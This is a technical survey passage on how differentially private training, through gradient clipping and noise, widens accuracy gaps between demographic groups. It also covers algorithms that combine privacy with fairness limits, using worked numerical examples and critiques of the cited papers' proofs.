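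5. **The non-private error on each kind of case.** Without it, one cannot tell how much of a gap is due to privacy.

These measurements use the private data, so publishing them adds to the privacy loss. The counts can be released with little loss. With the Gaussian noise that a headcount needs at ε = 1, a lender could usually distinguish 5 records from 50, but not from 10. The change in accuracy from retraining without a subpopulation is harder to release privately, because it may depend on one or two people.

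## How private training raises the loss of some groups more than others

Researchers first saw privacy widen the accuracy gap between groups in models trained with DP-SGD. The lower bound for rare subgroups and the upper bound for convex models explain little about this method. Later work explains the wider gap by calculating how noise and clipping change each group's loss.

The main measure in this section is a group's excess risk, which is how much higher its average loss is under the private model than under the non-private one. The difference in excess risk between two groups is therefore the gap in average loss that private training adds.

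### The first experiments

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to classify faces as male or female, using 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people. DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces than for the lighter-skinned ones. There is some doubt about the cause, because the darker-skinned faces came from a different collection. The 5,000 test photographs also had the same proportions as the training data, so only about 83 of them showed darker-skinned people.

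Their test on handwritten digits is easier to interpret. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. With ordinary training, the model classified 99% of 2s and 97% of 8s correctly. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it classified 98% and 77% correctly, so the gap grew from 2 points to 21. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on 8s by 4 points, to 93%, while the two together lowered it by 20.

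A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, but their gradients were long enough to stand out from the noise when they weren't clipped. With both clipping and noise, the network never learned the 8s properly. After 60 passes through the data, the average gradient of the 8s before clipping still had a length of 110, compared with 11 for the common digits.

Class size did not fully explain how well the private model did on each class. In another experiment, on photographs of plants and animals, the model did well on reptiles even though they were a fairly small class.

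### Noise and the curvature of the loss

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, started with output perturbation, where the effect of noise is simplest. Let θ be the trained parameters and ν the noise vector, whose coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance σ². For small noise, the average loss of group a is approximately

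L_a(θ + ν) ≈ L_a(θ) + g_a · ν + ½ · Σ H_ij ν_i ν_j.

Here g_a is the slope of the group's loss, and the numbers H_ij form its Hessian H_a, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. The slope term averages to zero over the noise, because ν is as likely to point one way as the other. The terms with i ≠ j also average to zero, because the coordinates are independent. Each ν_i² averages σ², which leaves

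excess risk of group a ≈ ½ · σ² · Tr(H_a),

where the trace Tr(H_a) is the sum of the curvatures H_11, H_22 and so on. Noise hurts a group more if its loss curves more sharply around the trained parameters. (The theorem defines H_a as a sum over the group's records, but the proof needs the average. With a sum, a group's excess risk would appear to grow with its size.)

In logistic regression, a person with features x and predicted probability p contributes p(1 − p) · ‖x‖² to the trace. The term p(1 − p) is largest at p = 50%, on the decision boundary, and ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input. Suppose everyone in group A has an input of length 1 and a predicted probability of 90%, and everyone in group B has an input of length 2 and a predicted probability of 60%. With 3,900 records, a penalty of 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.5 at ε = 1 and 2 at ε = 0.25.

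| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.09 | 0.96 |
| Excess risk at ε = 1, by the formula | 0.011 | 0.120 |
| Excess risk at ε = 1, exact | 0.012 | 0.109 |
| Excess risk at ε = 0.25, by the formula | 0.18 | 1.92 |
| Excess risk at ε = 0.25, exact | 0.21 | 1.04 |

Group B's trace is nearly 11 times as large. Its longer inputs contribute a factor of 4, and being closer to the boundary contributes a factor of 2.7. The formula is accurate at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.25 its estimate of group B's excess risk is nearly twice the true value. The formula assumes that the loss keeps curving upwards, whereas the logistic loss straightens out far from the boundary.

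For squared-error loss the formula is exact, and the trace depends only on the inputs. Groups with the same average *squared* input length therefore have the same excess risk. Tran and colleagues give the condition as the same average length, which is not sufficient. If every input in one group has length 1, while half the inputs in another group have length 0.5 and half have length 1.5, the average lengths match but the second group's excess risk is 25% higher.

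With more than two classes, the factor p(1 − p) becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. This measures how uncertain the model is, although Tran and colleagues interpret it as closeness to the decision boundary. With ten classes, a person on the boundary between two of them, with a probability of 50% for each, has a factor of 0.5. If the model instead gives one class 60% and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the factor is 0.62, even though the person is well away from any boundary.

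They tested the prediction by training logistic regressions with output perturbation at ε from 0.005 to 0.5, averaging over 100 runs. Groups with larger traces tended to have higher excess risk, and the relationship weakened as ε rose.

A higher loss does not always mean worse decisions. Suppose that σ = 0.2 and compare two groups:

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Score (distance from zero) | 0.2 | 2 |
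| Length of input | 1 | 2 |
| Excess risk | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Decisions that noise flips | 16% | almost none |

Group D has the higher excess risk, but only group C's decisions change. The logistic loss also rises by the same amount whether the model was right or wrong about a person, but a flipped decision can correct an error. Margins are therefore a better guide than the trace for a lender who cares about approvals.

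### Clipping and noise in DP-SGD

For DP-SGD, Tran and colleagues apply the same kind of expansion to a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, b the batch size, g the average gradient over the whole dataset and ḡ the same average after clipping. A subscript B means that the average is over one batch. Compared with an ordinary step, a private step raises group a's loss by about the sum of two terms:

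- clipping: η · g_a · (g − ḡ) + ½ · η² · (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B])
- noise: ½ · η² · Tr(H_a) · C²σ²/b²

The first part of the clipping term is the amount by which the removed part of the gradient would have reduced the group's loss. In the experiments, it was much larger than the part with the Hessian. The noise term is the output perturbation formula with the variance of the noise added in one step. Tran and colleagues don't divide this variance by b², where b is the batch size, although their algorithm divides the noise by b. At their batch size of 32, this makes the noise term in the printed formula about a thousand times too large.

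The threshold C trades one kind of harm for the other. Doubling C quadruples the noise term but leaves more gradients unclipped.

A small learning rate does not make the noise harmless, even though the noise term contains η² and the clipping term mostly η, because a smaller learning rate requires more steps. If the lender halves η and doubles the number of steps, keeping ε fixed means roughly doubling σ². The noise term per step then roughly halves, but there are twice as many steps, so the total is about the same.

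Clipping falls hardest on groups with long gradients. In logistic regression, a person's gradient has length |p − y| · ‖x‖, where y is the true label coded as 0 or 1. Long gradients therefore come from long inputs and from people about whom the model is wrong. Tran and colleagues also give a condition under which clipping must harm group a more than group b:

‖g_a‖ · (f_a − f_a²/2) ≥ 2.5 · C + ‖g_b‖ · (1 + f_b + f_b²/2),

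where f_a and f_b are the groups' shares of the data. The condition is very demanding. For groups of equal size, a's average gradient has to be more than 4.3 times as long as b's. If a makes up 10% of the data, it has to be more than 24 times as long. At the minimum of the non-private loss the two groups' gradients cancel, so a's is only 1 or 9 times as long, and the condition fails there for groups of any size. It can hold only away from that minimum, for example early in training.

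This condition also requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is not convex. The split into clipping and noise terms doesn't require convexity, but it covers only a single step in which private and non-private training start from the same parameters. Their parameters soon differ, so adding up the terms over many steps doesn't give the final gap. The MNIST result shows that this can matter a lot, since the combined effect of clipping and noise is far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

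Tran and colleagues found that changing the groups' relative sizes in three tabular datasets had no noticeable effect on excess risk. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the number of 8s in the training images did matter, especially when only 50 were left. A likely reason is that people in different groups of a tabular dataset mostly follow the same pattern, so each group's records help the model predict for the others, while a network has to learn what an 8 looks like mainly from 8s.

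To reduce the gap, Tran and colleagues changed the training objective to penalize differences between groups in the two terms. This narrowed the gap in excess risk in six of eight cases. The method requires each person's group label during training, and penalties that are too strong can widen the gap.

### When clipping changes the direction of training

Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that the main harm arises when clipping changes the direction of the average gradient. A higher learning rate can make up for steps that are too short, but steps in the wrong direction can lead to a worse model.

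Suppose a batch contains two people from the majority, each with gradient (0.8, −0.6), and one person from the minority, with gradient (0, 3). Clipping at C = 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but shrinks the minority's to (0, 1), which turns the average by 55 degrees. A person's loss falls, per unit of learning rate, at a rate equal to the dot product of the average gradient and that person's own gradient.

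| Update | Average gradient | Fall in loss, majority | Fall in loss, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (0.53, 0.60) | 0.07 | 1.80 |
| Original direction, clipped length | (0.36, 0.40) | 0.04 | 1.21 |
| Clipping | (0.53, −0.07) | 0.47 | −0.20 |

Without clipping, the step lowers both groups' losses. With clipping, it raises the minority's loss and lowers the majority's loss faster than the unclipped step does. If clipping had only shortened the step without changing its direction, both losses would still have fallen, but more slowly.

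Esipova and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training networks without privacy noise on a version of MNIST with few 8s. One network took steps in the original direction with the clipped length, and classified 93.5% of 8s correctly. Another took steps in the clipped direction with the original length, and classified 84.1% correctly. This supports their argument that the error in direction does more harm, although the second network took longer steps than clipping would have allowed, which may have increased the harm.

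They also derive a condition for when direction errors harm one group more than another. It too covers a single step and assumes a convex loss, but it uses the angles between gradients as well as their lengths. In a test on the Adult dataset, it closely tracked how much more direction errors harmed one sex than the other. Tran and colleagues' condition did not detect the difference in harm from clipping at any step.

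The case against noise as a cause is weaker. It relies on noise having mean zero, so that its errors tend to cancel out over training. But even if the errors cancel in the parameters, the loss still rises with the variance of the noise.

### DPSGD-Global-Adapt

One way to preserve the direction is to multiply every gradient by the same factor. *DPSGD-Global*, an earlier method, picks a large number Z, multiplies gradients of length up to Z by C/Z, and discards longer ones. Discarding the longest gradients could harm exactly the groups that clipping harms, so Esipova and colleagues changed the method in two ways and called the result DPSGD-Global-Adapt:

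1. It shortens a gradient longer than Z to length C instead of discarding it.
2. It adjusts Z after every step. It counts the gradients in the batch that are longer than a chosen multiple of Z and adds noise to the count. If their share of the batch is above a target, Z goes up, and otherwise it goes down.

With a target of 10%, Z falls by about 10% when no gradients are too long and rises by about 11% when 20% of them are. The count of gradients that are too long needs little accuracy, so it adds almost nothing to ε. The method doesn't use anyone's group membership.

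In the three-gradient example, setting Z = 3 shrinks the average gradient to a third of its original length, (0.18, 0.20), without changing its direction. The minority's loss now falls by 0.60 per unit of learning rate, and the majority's by 0.02.

Each step of DPSGD-Global-Adapt is a DP-SGD step with threshold Z and learning rate ηC/Z. Clipping at Z and then multiplying by C/Z gives exactly the gradients described above, and multiplying noise with standard deviation σZ by C/Z gives noise with standard deviation σC. The method's advantage over DP-SGD with a fixed threshold comes from choosing and updating the threshold automatically, but it adds more noise relative to the gradients. In the example, the threshold rises from 1 to 3, so at the same effective learning rate Tran and colleagues' noise term is nine times as large.

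Esipova and colleagues' main results are averages over five runs. The added gap here is in percentage points of accuracy.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (2s and 8s), non-private | 98.0% | 84.3% | |
| DP-SGD, ε = 5.9 | 89.0% | 26.3% | 48.9 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt, ε = 5.9 | 92.0% | 65.5% | 12.8 |
| CelebA (without and with glasses), non-private | 95.8% | 89.7% | |
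| DP-SGD, ε = 2.49 | 86.5% | 74.0% | 6.4 |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt, ε = 2.49 | 94.2% | 84.5% | 3.6 |

Both groups gained accuracy, so this is not levelling down. But the DP-SGD baseline looks weak. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's DP-SGD network got 77% of 8s right, more than DPSGD-Global-Adapt did here, with a similar ε and about as many 8s in the training data. Their network was different, so the comparison is rough, but a better fixed threshold might have produced much of the improvement in the table. This possibility was examined in later re-tests.

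### Bounded adaptive clipping

An adaptive clipping threshold can also fall too far. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a model that has to learn a single number, the mean (0.4) of a dataset in which 60% of the values are 0 and 40% are 1. In this example, the threshold falls whenever fewer than half of the gradients exceed it.

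As the estimate nears 0, the majority's gradients become small and only the minority's exceed the threshold. The minority is 40% of the data, so fewer than half of the gradients exceed the threshold, and it keeps falling. Eventually a minority gradient has hardly more influence than a majority one, however wrong the estimate is for the minority. The larger group then determines the result, and the estimate ends up at 0.

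Zhao and colleagues' remedy is a lower bound on the clipping threshold, but the bound has to be high enough. With a threshold C of at most 0.6, training settles at the estimate m where the majority's pull, 0.6m, equals the minority's clipped pull, 0.4C.

| Floor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest a floor of 0.1 when there is no time for tuning, but that would hardly help in this example. Aiming for fewer than 40% of gradients above the threshold would also have prevented the collapse. But this fails if the minority is smaller than the target share, and the 8s make up only about 1% of the unbalanced MNIST data.

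They tested the method on that version of MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), CelebA, Adult and the Dutch census dataset. The table shows a small network's accuracy on its worst class, averaged over ten runs. They tuned every method but did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

| Dataset | ε | Fixed threshold | Adaptive, no floor | Adaptive with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with few 8s | 1 | 62.6% | 64.6% | 70.1% |
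| MNIST with few 8s | 4 | 72.4% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | 1 | 39.4% | 41.1% | 48.9% |
| Fashion MNIST | 4 | 41.7% | 40.3% | 54.6% |

The floor raised the worst class's accuracy in every row of the table, and average accuracy across classes stayed about the same or rose slightly. At ε = 4, a well-tuned fixed threshold also beat the adaptive threshold without a floor on both datasets. This is weaker evidence against DPSGD-Global-Adapt than it seems, because the adaptive version in the table adjusts its threshold toward the point where half of all gradients exceed 2.5 times its value. It therefore clips most gradients, whereas Esipova and colleagues set Z to clip few.

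On the Adult and Dutch datasets, the improvement over a fixed threshold was not statistically significant. At ε = 0.2 on Adult, accuracy with the floor was 92.4% for women and 81.0% for men, compared with 92.0% and 80.8% with a fixed threshold.

Counting the privacy loss from tuning also affects the comparison, because bounded adaptive clipping has an extra setting to tune, the floor. On Fashion MNIST with a total ε of 6.3, accuracy on the worst class was 42% under bounded adaptive clipping and 47% under a method that rescales all gradients to nearly the same length. At a total ε of 9.8, bounded adaptive clipping was ahead, with 56% against 53%.

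Like Zhou and Bassily's algorithm, the method in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) focuses on the worst-off of several known groups. It adjusts both sampling and clipping in DP-SGD during training. In experiments, it was more accurate for the worst-off group than earlier private methods, without lowering overall accuracy.

### Why balanced groups can still fare differently

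Group size does not appear in the formula ½σ² · Tr(H_a). Even if groups A and B in the logistic regression example had 10,000 members each, noise would still raise B's loss about ten times as much as A's at ε = 1. A group's share of the data is also only one of several factors in Xu and Chen's bounds for DP-SGD.

Esipova and colleagues sampled the Adult dataset to get about 14,000 men and 14,000 women, and clipping still harmed one sex more than the other. Zhao and colleagues used Fashion MNIST, which has 6,000 training images of each kind of clothing. With a fixed clipping threshold at ε = 4, average accuracy was 83%, but accuracy on the worst class was 42%. Shirts, pullovers and coats look alike, so many of them are near a decision boundary. The study compared only private methods, so it doesn't show how much of that gap privacy added.

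Private training can also raise a group's loss because its members differ more from one another. Suppose a model again learns a single number, for two groups of 100 people. Everyone in the first group has the value 0, while half of the second group have 0 and half have 4. Without clipping, the estimate is 1. With a threshold of 0.3, it settles at 0.1, because clipping limits how much the 50 people with the value 4 can raise it. The loss, measured as half the average squared error, falls from 0.5 to 0.005 in the first group and rises from 2.5 to 3.8 in the second. Raising the threshold to 3 would bring the estimate back to 1 on average, but would require ten times as much noise.

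## The price of learning under a privacy and a fairness constraint together

Better clipping can shrink the added gap, but it doesn't guarantee that the gap stays below a chosen level. A lender could set a limit, such as at most 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and require the learner to meet it while also satisfying DP. The impossibility theorem for pure DP does not rule this out, because the methods below guarantee fairness only with high probability. Xue and Yu (2026), in *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy*, work out how much accuracy is lost when both requirements are imposed. Unless stated otherwise, the gap in this section is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates.

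### The best classifier under a limit on the gap

Suppose the lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and can see which group each applicant belongs to. With no limit on the gap, the most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance is at least 50%. If that rule approves group A more often than group B by more than the limit α, the most accurate rule within the limit uses a different threshold for each group:

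- group A: approve if the chance is at least ½ + τ/(2π_A)
- group B: approve if the chance is at least ½ − τ/(2π_B)

Here π_A and π_B are the groups' shares of the population, and τ is the smallest shift that brings the gap down to α. If 80% of applicants are in A, 20% are in B, and τ = 0.08, the thresholds are 55% for A and 30% for B.

The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing its approval rate by one point affects fewer people. Approving rather than refusing someone in B with a 30% chance of repaying adds 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 expected errors. Since B is a fifth of the population, raising its approval rate by one point this way lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 points. Refusing people in A with a 55% chance of repaying lowers overall accuracy by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 points for each point taken off A's approval rate. If these two losses differed, the lender could close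 the same gap with less loss of accuracy by moving one threshold more and the other less. τ is the accuracy lost by closing the gap by one more point.

Accuracy falls faster as the limit on disparity gets stricter. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, estimated such thresholds without a privacy constraint on the Adult dataset. Reducing the disparity from 13.5 points to 11.5 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, while reducing it from 3.3 to 1.3 lowered accuracy by 0.3.

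### How CDP-Fair works

A real lender has to estimate the chances, the group shares and τ from data. Xue and Yu's algorithm for a single dataset, CDP-Fair, does so in these steps:

1. Split the records at random into a training half and a calibration half.
2. On the training half, estimate each group's share and add Gaussian noise.
3. Also on the training half, estimate the chance of repaying for every possible applicant by averaging over similar people in the same group. To make this private, add a smooth random function to the estimates.
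4. On the calibration half, compute the gap that each possible shift τ would produce. Plotted against τ, this gap is a curve that never rises, because a larger shift refuses more people in A and approves more in B.
5. Draw one number from a normal distribution and move the whole curve up or down by that amount.
6. Choose the shift closest to zero at which the moved curve lies between −α and α.

Suppose the gap with no shift is 20 points and the limit is 10. If the random draw is +2 points, the moved curve starts at 22 and reaches 10 where the original curve is at 8, so the classifier's gap on the calibration data is about 8 points. A draw of −2 gives a gap of about 12. When the limit binds, the noise therefore changes the gap by about its own size, and about half of all runs exceed the limit. Xue and Yu suggest aiming for a stricter limit to allow for this.

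### Why one noisy shift is supposed to be enough

Adding separate noise to the gap at each of the many possible values of τ would use up a lot of privacy. Xue and Yu argue that one draw of noise is enough because the gap never rises as τ increases. For any positive t, the chosen shift is at most t if the noisy gap at t is at most α. This condition depends on a single noisy number, which the Gaussian mechanism protects, so the probability that the chosen shift is at most t satisfies the DP inequality for every t.

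Differential privacy requires the inequality to hold for every set of outputs, but the proof covers only sets of the form "at most t". The calibration curve is a step function that drops only where some person's decision changes, so a nonzero chosen shift is exactly the value at which one particular person's decision changes.

As published, CDP-Fair does not satisfy the DP guarantee it aims for. If Anna belongs to the smaller group, which has n calibration records, her step is 1/n high. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of 9.7/n, so the chosen shift lands on her value with a probability of up to 4%. If someone else's record replaces hers and nobody else shares her value, that probability is zero. DP would therefore allow a probability of at most e^ε · 0 + δ, or 0.001%, when her record is included. An attacker who knows Anna's features can calculate her value from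 the released classifier, and an exact match with the shift would practically prove that she was in the data. Rounding the shift to a fixed grid would not fix this, since Anna could be the only person between two grid points.

Their other algorithm, FDP-Fair, avoids the problem. It fixes the grid in advance and counts the people whose values fall into each interval. It also counts them in intervals twice as wide, four times as wide and so on, and adds noise to every count. A grid of 8,192 intervals needs only 13 widths, and each person appears in only one interval of each width. The later steps use only the noisy counts, so they cannot weaken the privacy guarantee.

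The noise is larger than in CDP-Fair, though. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 with 13 levels, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 25 people. Finding how many people lie beyond a given shift means summing as many as 13 counts, which raises the standard deviation to as much as 90 people. The single shift in CDP-Fair amounts to 9.7 people in the smaller group.

FDP-Fair can also combine data from several servers, such as those of hospitals that will not share records. Each server adds its own noise, so splitting a fixed number of records evenly among five servers makes the privacy noise in the combined estimate about 2.2 times as large as it would be with one server.

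### How far the gap can exceed its limit

For CDP-Fair with N records, Xue and Yu prove that the gap in the population exceeds α by at most about

1/√N + 1/(Nε),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is sampling error and the second is privacy noise. This part of the analysis does not depend on the flawed privacy proof, but it describes an algorithm that is less private than intended. The bound for FDP-Fair has an extra term for errors in estimating people's chances.

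The formula contains only the total number of records because the theorem assumes that each group's share of the population stays above some fixed constant. The algorithm itself sets the noise by the number of calibration records in the smaller group, n:

σ = 2 · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (nε).

The proof also uses n until its last line, where it replaces n with N under the assumption about group shares. Without that replacement, the bound for a group with share p is about 1/√(Np) + 1/(Npε).

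The next table gives typical errors in percentage points at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, assuming an approval rate near 50% and ignoring sampling error in the larger group. The last column covers a different method, explained below.

| Calibration records in the smaller group | Sampling error | Noise in CDP-Fair | Noise in a group's rate, Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
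| 500 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 5.7 |

With fewer than about 376 records from the smaller group, CDP-Fair's noise exceeds the sampling error. To stay within a 10-point limit 95% of the time, a lender with 500 records from that group would have to aim for a gap of about 5 points. With 50 records, it would have to aim 34 points below the limit, so it could not meet the limit this way.

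### Adjusting two approval rates

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, offer a simpler method with a sounder privacy proof. They start with any privately trained classifier and measure the share of each group that it approves. They add Laplace noise, which gives pure DP for a single number, to these two rates and treat the group sizes as public. The method then changes some decisions at random so that both groups have the average of the two approval rates.

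If the classifier approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the target is 40%. The method keeps each approval in A with probability 80% and turns each refusal in B into an approval with probability 14.3%. This changes 10% of the decisions in each group. No other way to equalize the approval rates gives a smaller sum of the two groups' percentages of changed decisions. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh count changes within each group because an average over the whole population could hide large changes in a small group.

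If the privacy parameters for the two rates are ε_A and ε_B, the expected gap is at most

1/(n_A ε_A) + 1/(n_B ε_B) + 1/(2√n_A) + 1/(2√n_B),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records in the groups. This has the same form as Xue and Yu's bound but keeps the group sizes visible. The last column of the table uses ε_A = ε_B = 0.5. Training the classifier on the same records uses up additional privacy.

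The method's weakness is that an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying is as likely to lose an approval as one with a 52% chance. With group thresholds, the lender instead refuses the people in A who are closest to the boundary, where an extra refusal reduces accuracy only slightly. Minimizing the number of changed decisions therefore does not necessarily minimize the loss of accuracy.

In experiments with logistic regression, they compared their method with DP-FERMI, whose private training objective includes a penalty on the gap. For each case, the table shows the DP-FERMI setting with accuracy closest to that of their method.

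| Dataset | ε | Ghoukasian and Asoodeh: accuracy | Gap (points) | DP-FERMI: accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3 | 77.63% | 0.74 | 77.70% | 1.82 |
| Adult | 9 | 77.90% | 0.91 | 77.82% | 1.21 |
| Credit Card | 3 | 78.44% | 0.86 | 78.46% | 1.93 |
| Credit Card | 9 | 79.00% | 0.56 | 78.95% | 1.05 |

The new method has the smaller gap every time, but always predicting the more common outcome would be nearly as accurate and would have a gap of zero. About 76% of the people in Adult earn no more than $50,000, and about 78% of those in Credit Card did not default.

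Both this method and Xue and Yu's algorithms protect a person's whole record, whereas some earlier methods, including one by Jagielski and colleagues, protect only group membership. Both also use each applicant's group when making a decision, which the law may forbid. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of the US Supreme Court's ban on using race in college admissions. It shows that a classifier without access to group membership has additional excess risk, because it must infer membership from other features. If the limit on the gap is very strict, its excess risk may stay large however much data it has.

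### Four sources of excess risk

Xue and Yu compare their classifier with the most accurate one that respects the limit, so their excess risk excludes the accuracy lost to the limit itself. The ordinary difference in error rates would be misleading because it can be negative, since a classifier that breaks the limit can be more accurate than the best one that respects it. They therefore use a measure from Zeng and colleagues that is never negative. It counts each decision that differs from the best fair classifier's, weighted by twice the distance between the person's chance of a positive label (repaying, in the example) and the fair threshold. Refusing someone in group B with a 35% chance of repaying, when the threshold is 30%, counts as 0.1.

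The bound on this excess risk has four parts. In the table, d is the number of features, β describes how smoothly people's chances vary with those features, and γ describes how quickly the share of people within a given distance of the threshold shrinks as that distance shrinks. The numbers are for N = 10,000, ε = 1 and β = γ = 1. They omit constants and logarithms, so they show only how the parts scale.

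| Source | Rate for one dataset | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | N^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) | 0.010 | 0.215 |
| Private classification | (Nε)^(−β(1+γ)/(β+d)) | 0.002 | 0.187 |
| Fairness | N^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Private fairness | (Nε)^(−(1+γ)/γ) | 0.00000001 | 0.00000001 |

The two classification parts are far larger because the learner has to estimate a function of d features, while fairness adds only one number to estimate, τ. Privacy makes the function especially hard to estimate because, if the learner averages over people within a distance h, the noise in each estimate is proportional to 1/h^d. At h = 0.2, that factor is 25 with two features and about 10 million with ten.

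For a large group, requiring fairness as well as privacy adds little excess risk beyond that of private classification. It can add more for a small group, because the two fairness parts depend on the group's own number of records. With γ = 1, the sampling and privacy parts are roughly the squares of the gap's sampling error and privacy noise. By the earlier table, both parts are about 0.0004 or 0.0005 with 500 calibration records. With 50, the sampling part is about 0.005 and the privacy part is about 0.038, nearly a hundred times its value with 500.

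The two fairness parts vanish when the best unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, since the correct τ is then zero. The theorem excludes cases where that classifier's gap is only just within the limit, because noise could make the learner impose an unnecessary shift. When the limit does bind, the theorem assumes that the gap changes quickly with τ near the correct value, because if the curve were flat there, a small error in the gap would move the threshold a long way.

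How much of this excess risk is unavoidable is only partly known. When the fairness limit doesn't bind, Xue and Yu's rate matches the best possible rate for private classification. For learning without privacy, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound that includes the fairness part. Their proof constructs two populations that have different fair thresholds but are too similar to distinguish reliably from a sample. Xue and Yu prove no matching lower bound for private learning when the limit binds, so a better algorithm might reduce the private fairness part. Hou and Zhang point out that this measure of excess risk is always smaller than the ordinary excess risk among fair classifiers, so it may understate how hard the problem is.

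### Xue and Yu's experiments

The simulated population has two features and a smaller group that makes up 30%. Xue and Yu report that the best unconstrained classifier errs 10.6% of the time and has a gap of 55.9 points. The procedure printed for generating the data gives a gap of only about 8 points, so it probably contains a misprint. They ran CDP-Fair 200 times for each setting, with 5,000 to 9,000 records and ε from 0.75 to 4.

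The average gap stayed below the limit in every setting. Error rates fell as ε or the number of records increased. They also fell as the limit loosened, until it no longer constrained the classifier. With 7,200 records on one server, FDP-Fair performed almost exactly like CDP-Fair, although it adds more noise. Dividing the same records among up to five servers made FDP-Fair less accurate.

They then used two real datasets. On Adult, with about 49,000 people, the task was to predict income from age, type of employer and education, with men and women as the groups. On 40,000 records from the Law School dataset, the task was to predict admission, with white and non-white applicants as the groups. On both datasets, the private classifiers kept the average gap below the limit, while the gap for those with no fairness step was far above the stricter limits. Privacy raised the error rate, but by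 less as ε grew.

Privacy also widened the gap between groups in the Law School results. As the fairness limit loosened, the fair non-private classifier's gap levelled off at the size it would have without the limit, but the private classifiers' gaps kept growing. Xue and Yu attribute this to bias from the data-selection step. They add that under strict privacy, one group's approval rate can fall close to zero, while the other's rises because more of its members get estimated chances close to 100%.

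These experiments support the claim about averages better than any claim about a single model. The average can be below the limit even when many runs exceed it, and a lender releases only one classifier. The values of ε would also be nominal even without the flaw in CDP-Fair's proof, because the algorithms in the simulations used the exact group shares instead of noisy ones and kept only 35 components of the random function that is supposed to hide individual records. The experiments on real data followed the procedure set in the simulations.

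### Minimizing the worst group's risk

A fairness constraint on approval rates can be met by refusing good applicants in the better-served group. Minimizing the worst-off group's loss does not encourage such refusals, because harming another group never lowers the worst loss. It still allows them, as long as the other group's loss does not exceed that of the worst-off group.

Zhou and Bassily study this goal under approximate DP for convex losses. Excess risk here means how much higher the worst group's expected loss is than the lowest value any model could achieve. With K records, G groups and d parameters, their main algorithm has an excess risk of about

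√(G/K) + G√d/(Kε),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm works in rounds, each with fresh data. In each round it finds the model with the lowest penalized worst-group loss, adds Gaussian noise to the parameters and passes the result on. The penalty keeps the new model close to the previous one, and its weight doubles every round. As the rounds go on, a single record can therefore move the model less, and the noise gets smaller.

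Since each group supplies n = K/G records, the formula becomes 1/√n + √d/(nε). This has the same form as the bounds on the approval gap, with an extra factor of √d in the second term because the learner has to protect d parameters instead of one or two rates. It depends on the size of the dataset only through the number of records per group.

The other algorithm treats the problem as a game between two players. One adjusts the model, and the other puts more weight on groups where a noisy estimate of the loss is high. The algorithm then draws its next records mostly from those groups. Its excess risk is about √(√d/(εK)) + √(G/K)/ε. The next table compares the two algorithms for K = 100,000, d = 100 and ε = 1, again leaving out constants.

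| Groups | Records per group, if equal | Equal samples from each group | More samples from groups with high loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.200 | 0.110 |

With many groups, it helps to collect more data from those on which the model does badly. But this requires being able to get new records from any group on request, and a lender, for example, can't get more applicants from a rare group that way. The first algorithm's rate is nearly optimal for fixed datasets of equal size, but Zhou and Bassily leave open what the best rate is when the learner can choose which groups to sample.

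### Watson's bound for small groups

Watson claims a general lower bound on unfairness, under which the gap for a group that makes up a share p of n records is at least about 1/(ε√(np)). Watson credits this bound to Cummings and colleagues, but their impossibility theorem for pure DP is a different kind of result.

Releasing the group's share p privately requires noise of about 1/(εn), so the relative error is about 1/(εnp). The noise in an approval rate inside the group is also about 1/(εnp), as it was for the bank's default rates. For a group of 500 at ε = 1, this direct calculation gives an error of 0.2 percentage points in the approval rate, whereas Watson's formula gives 4.5.

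Watson's own derivation shows where the discrepancy comes from. It divides the privacy noise, about 1/(εnp), by the sampling error, about 1/√(np). The resulting ratio, 1/(ε√(np)), correctly indicates when privacy is the main source of error in a group's statistics, but it does not measure a gap between groups.

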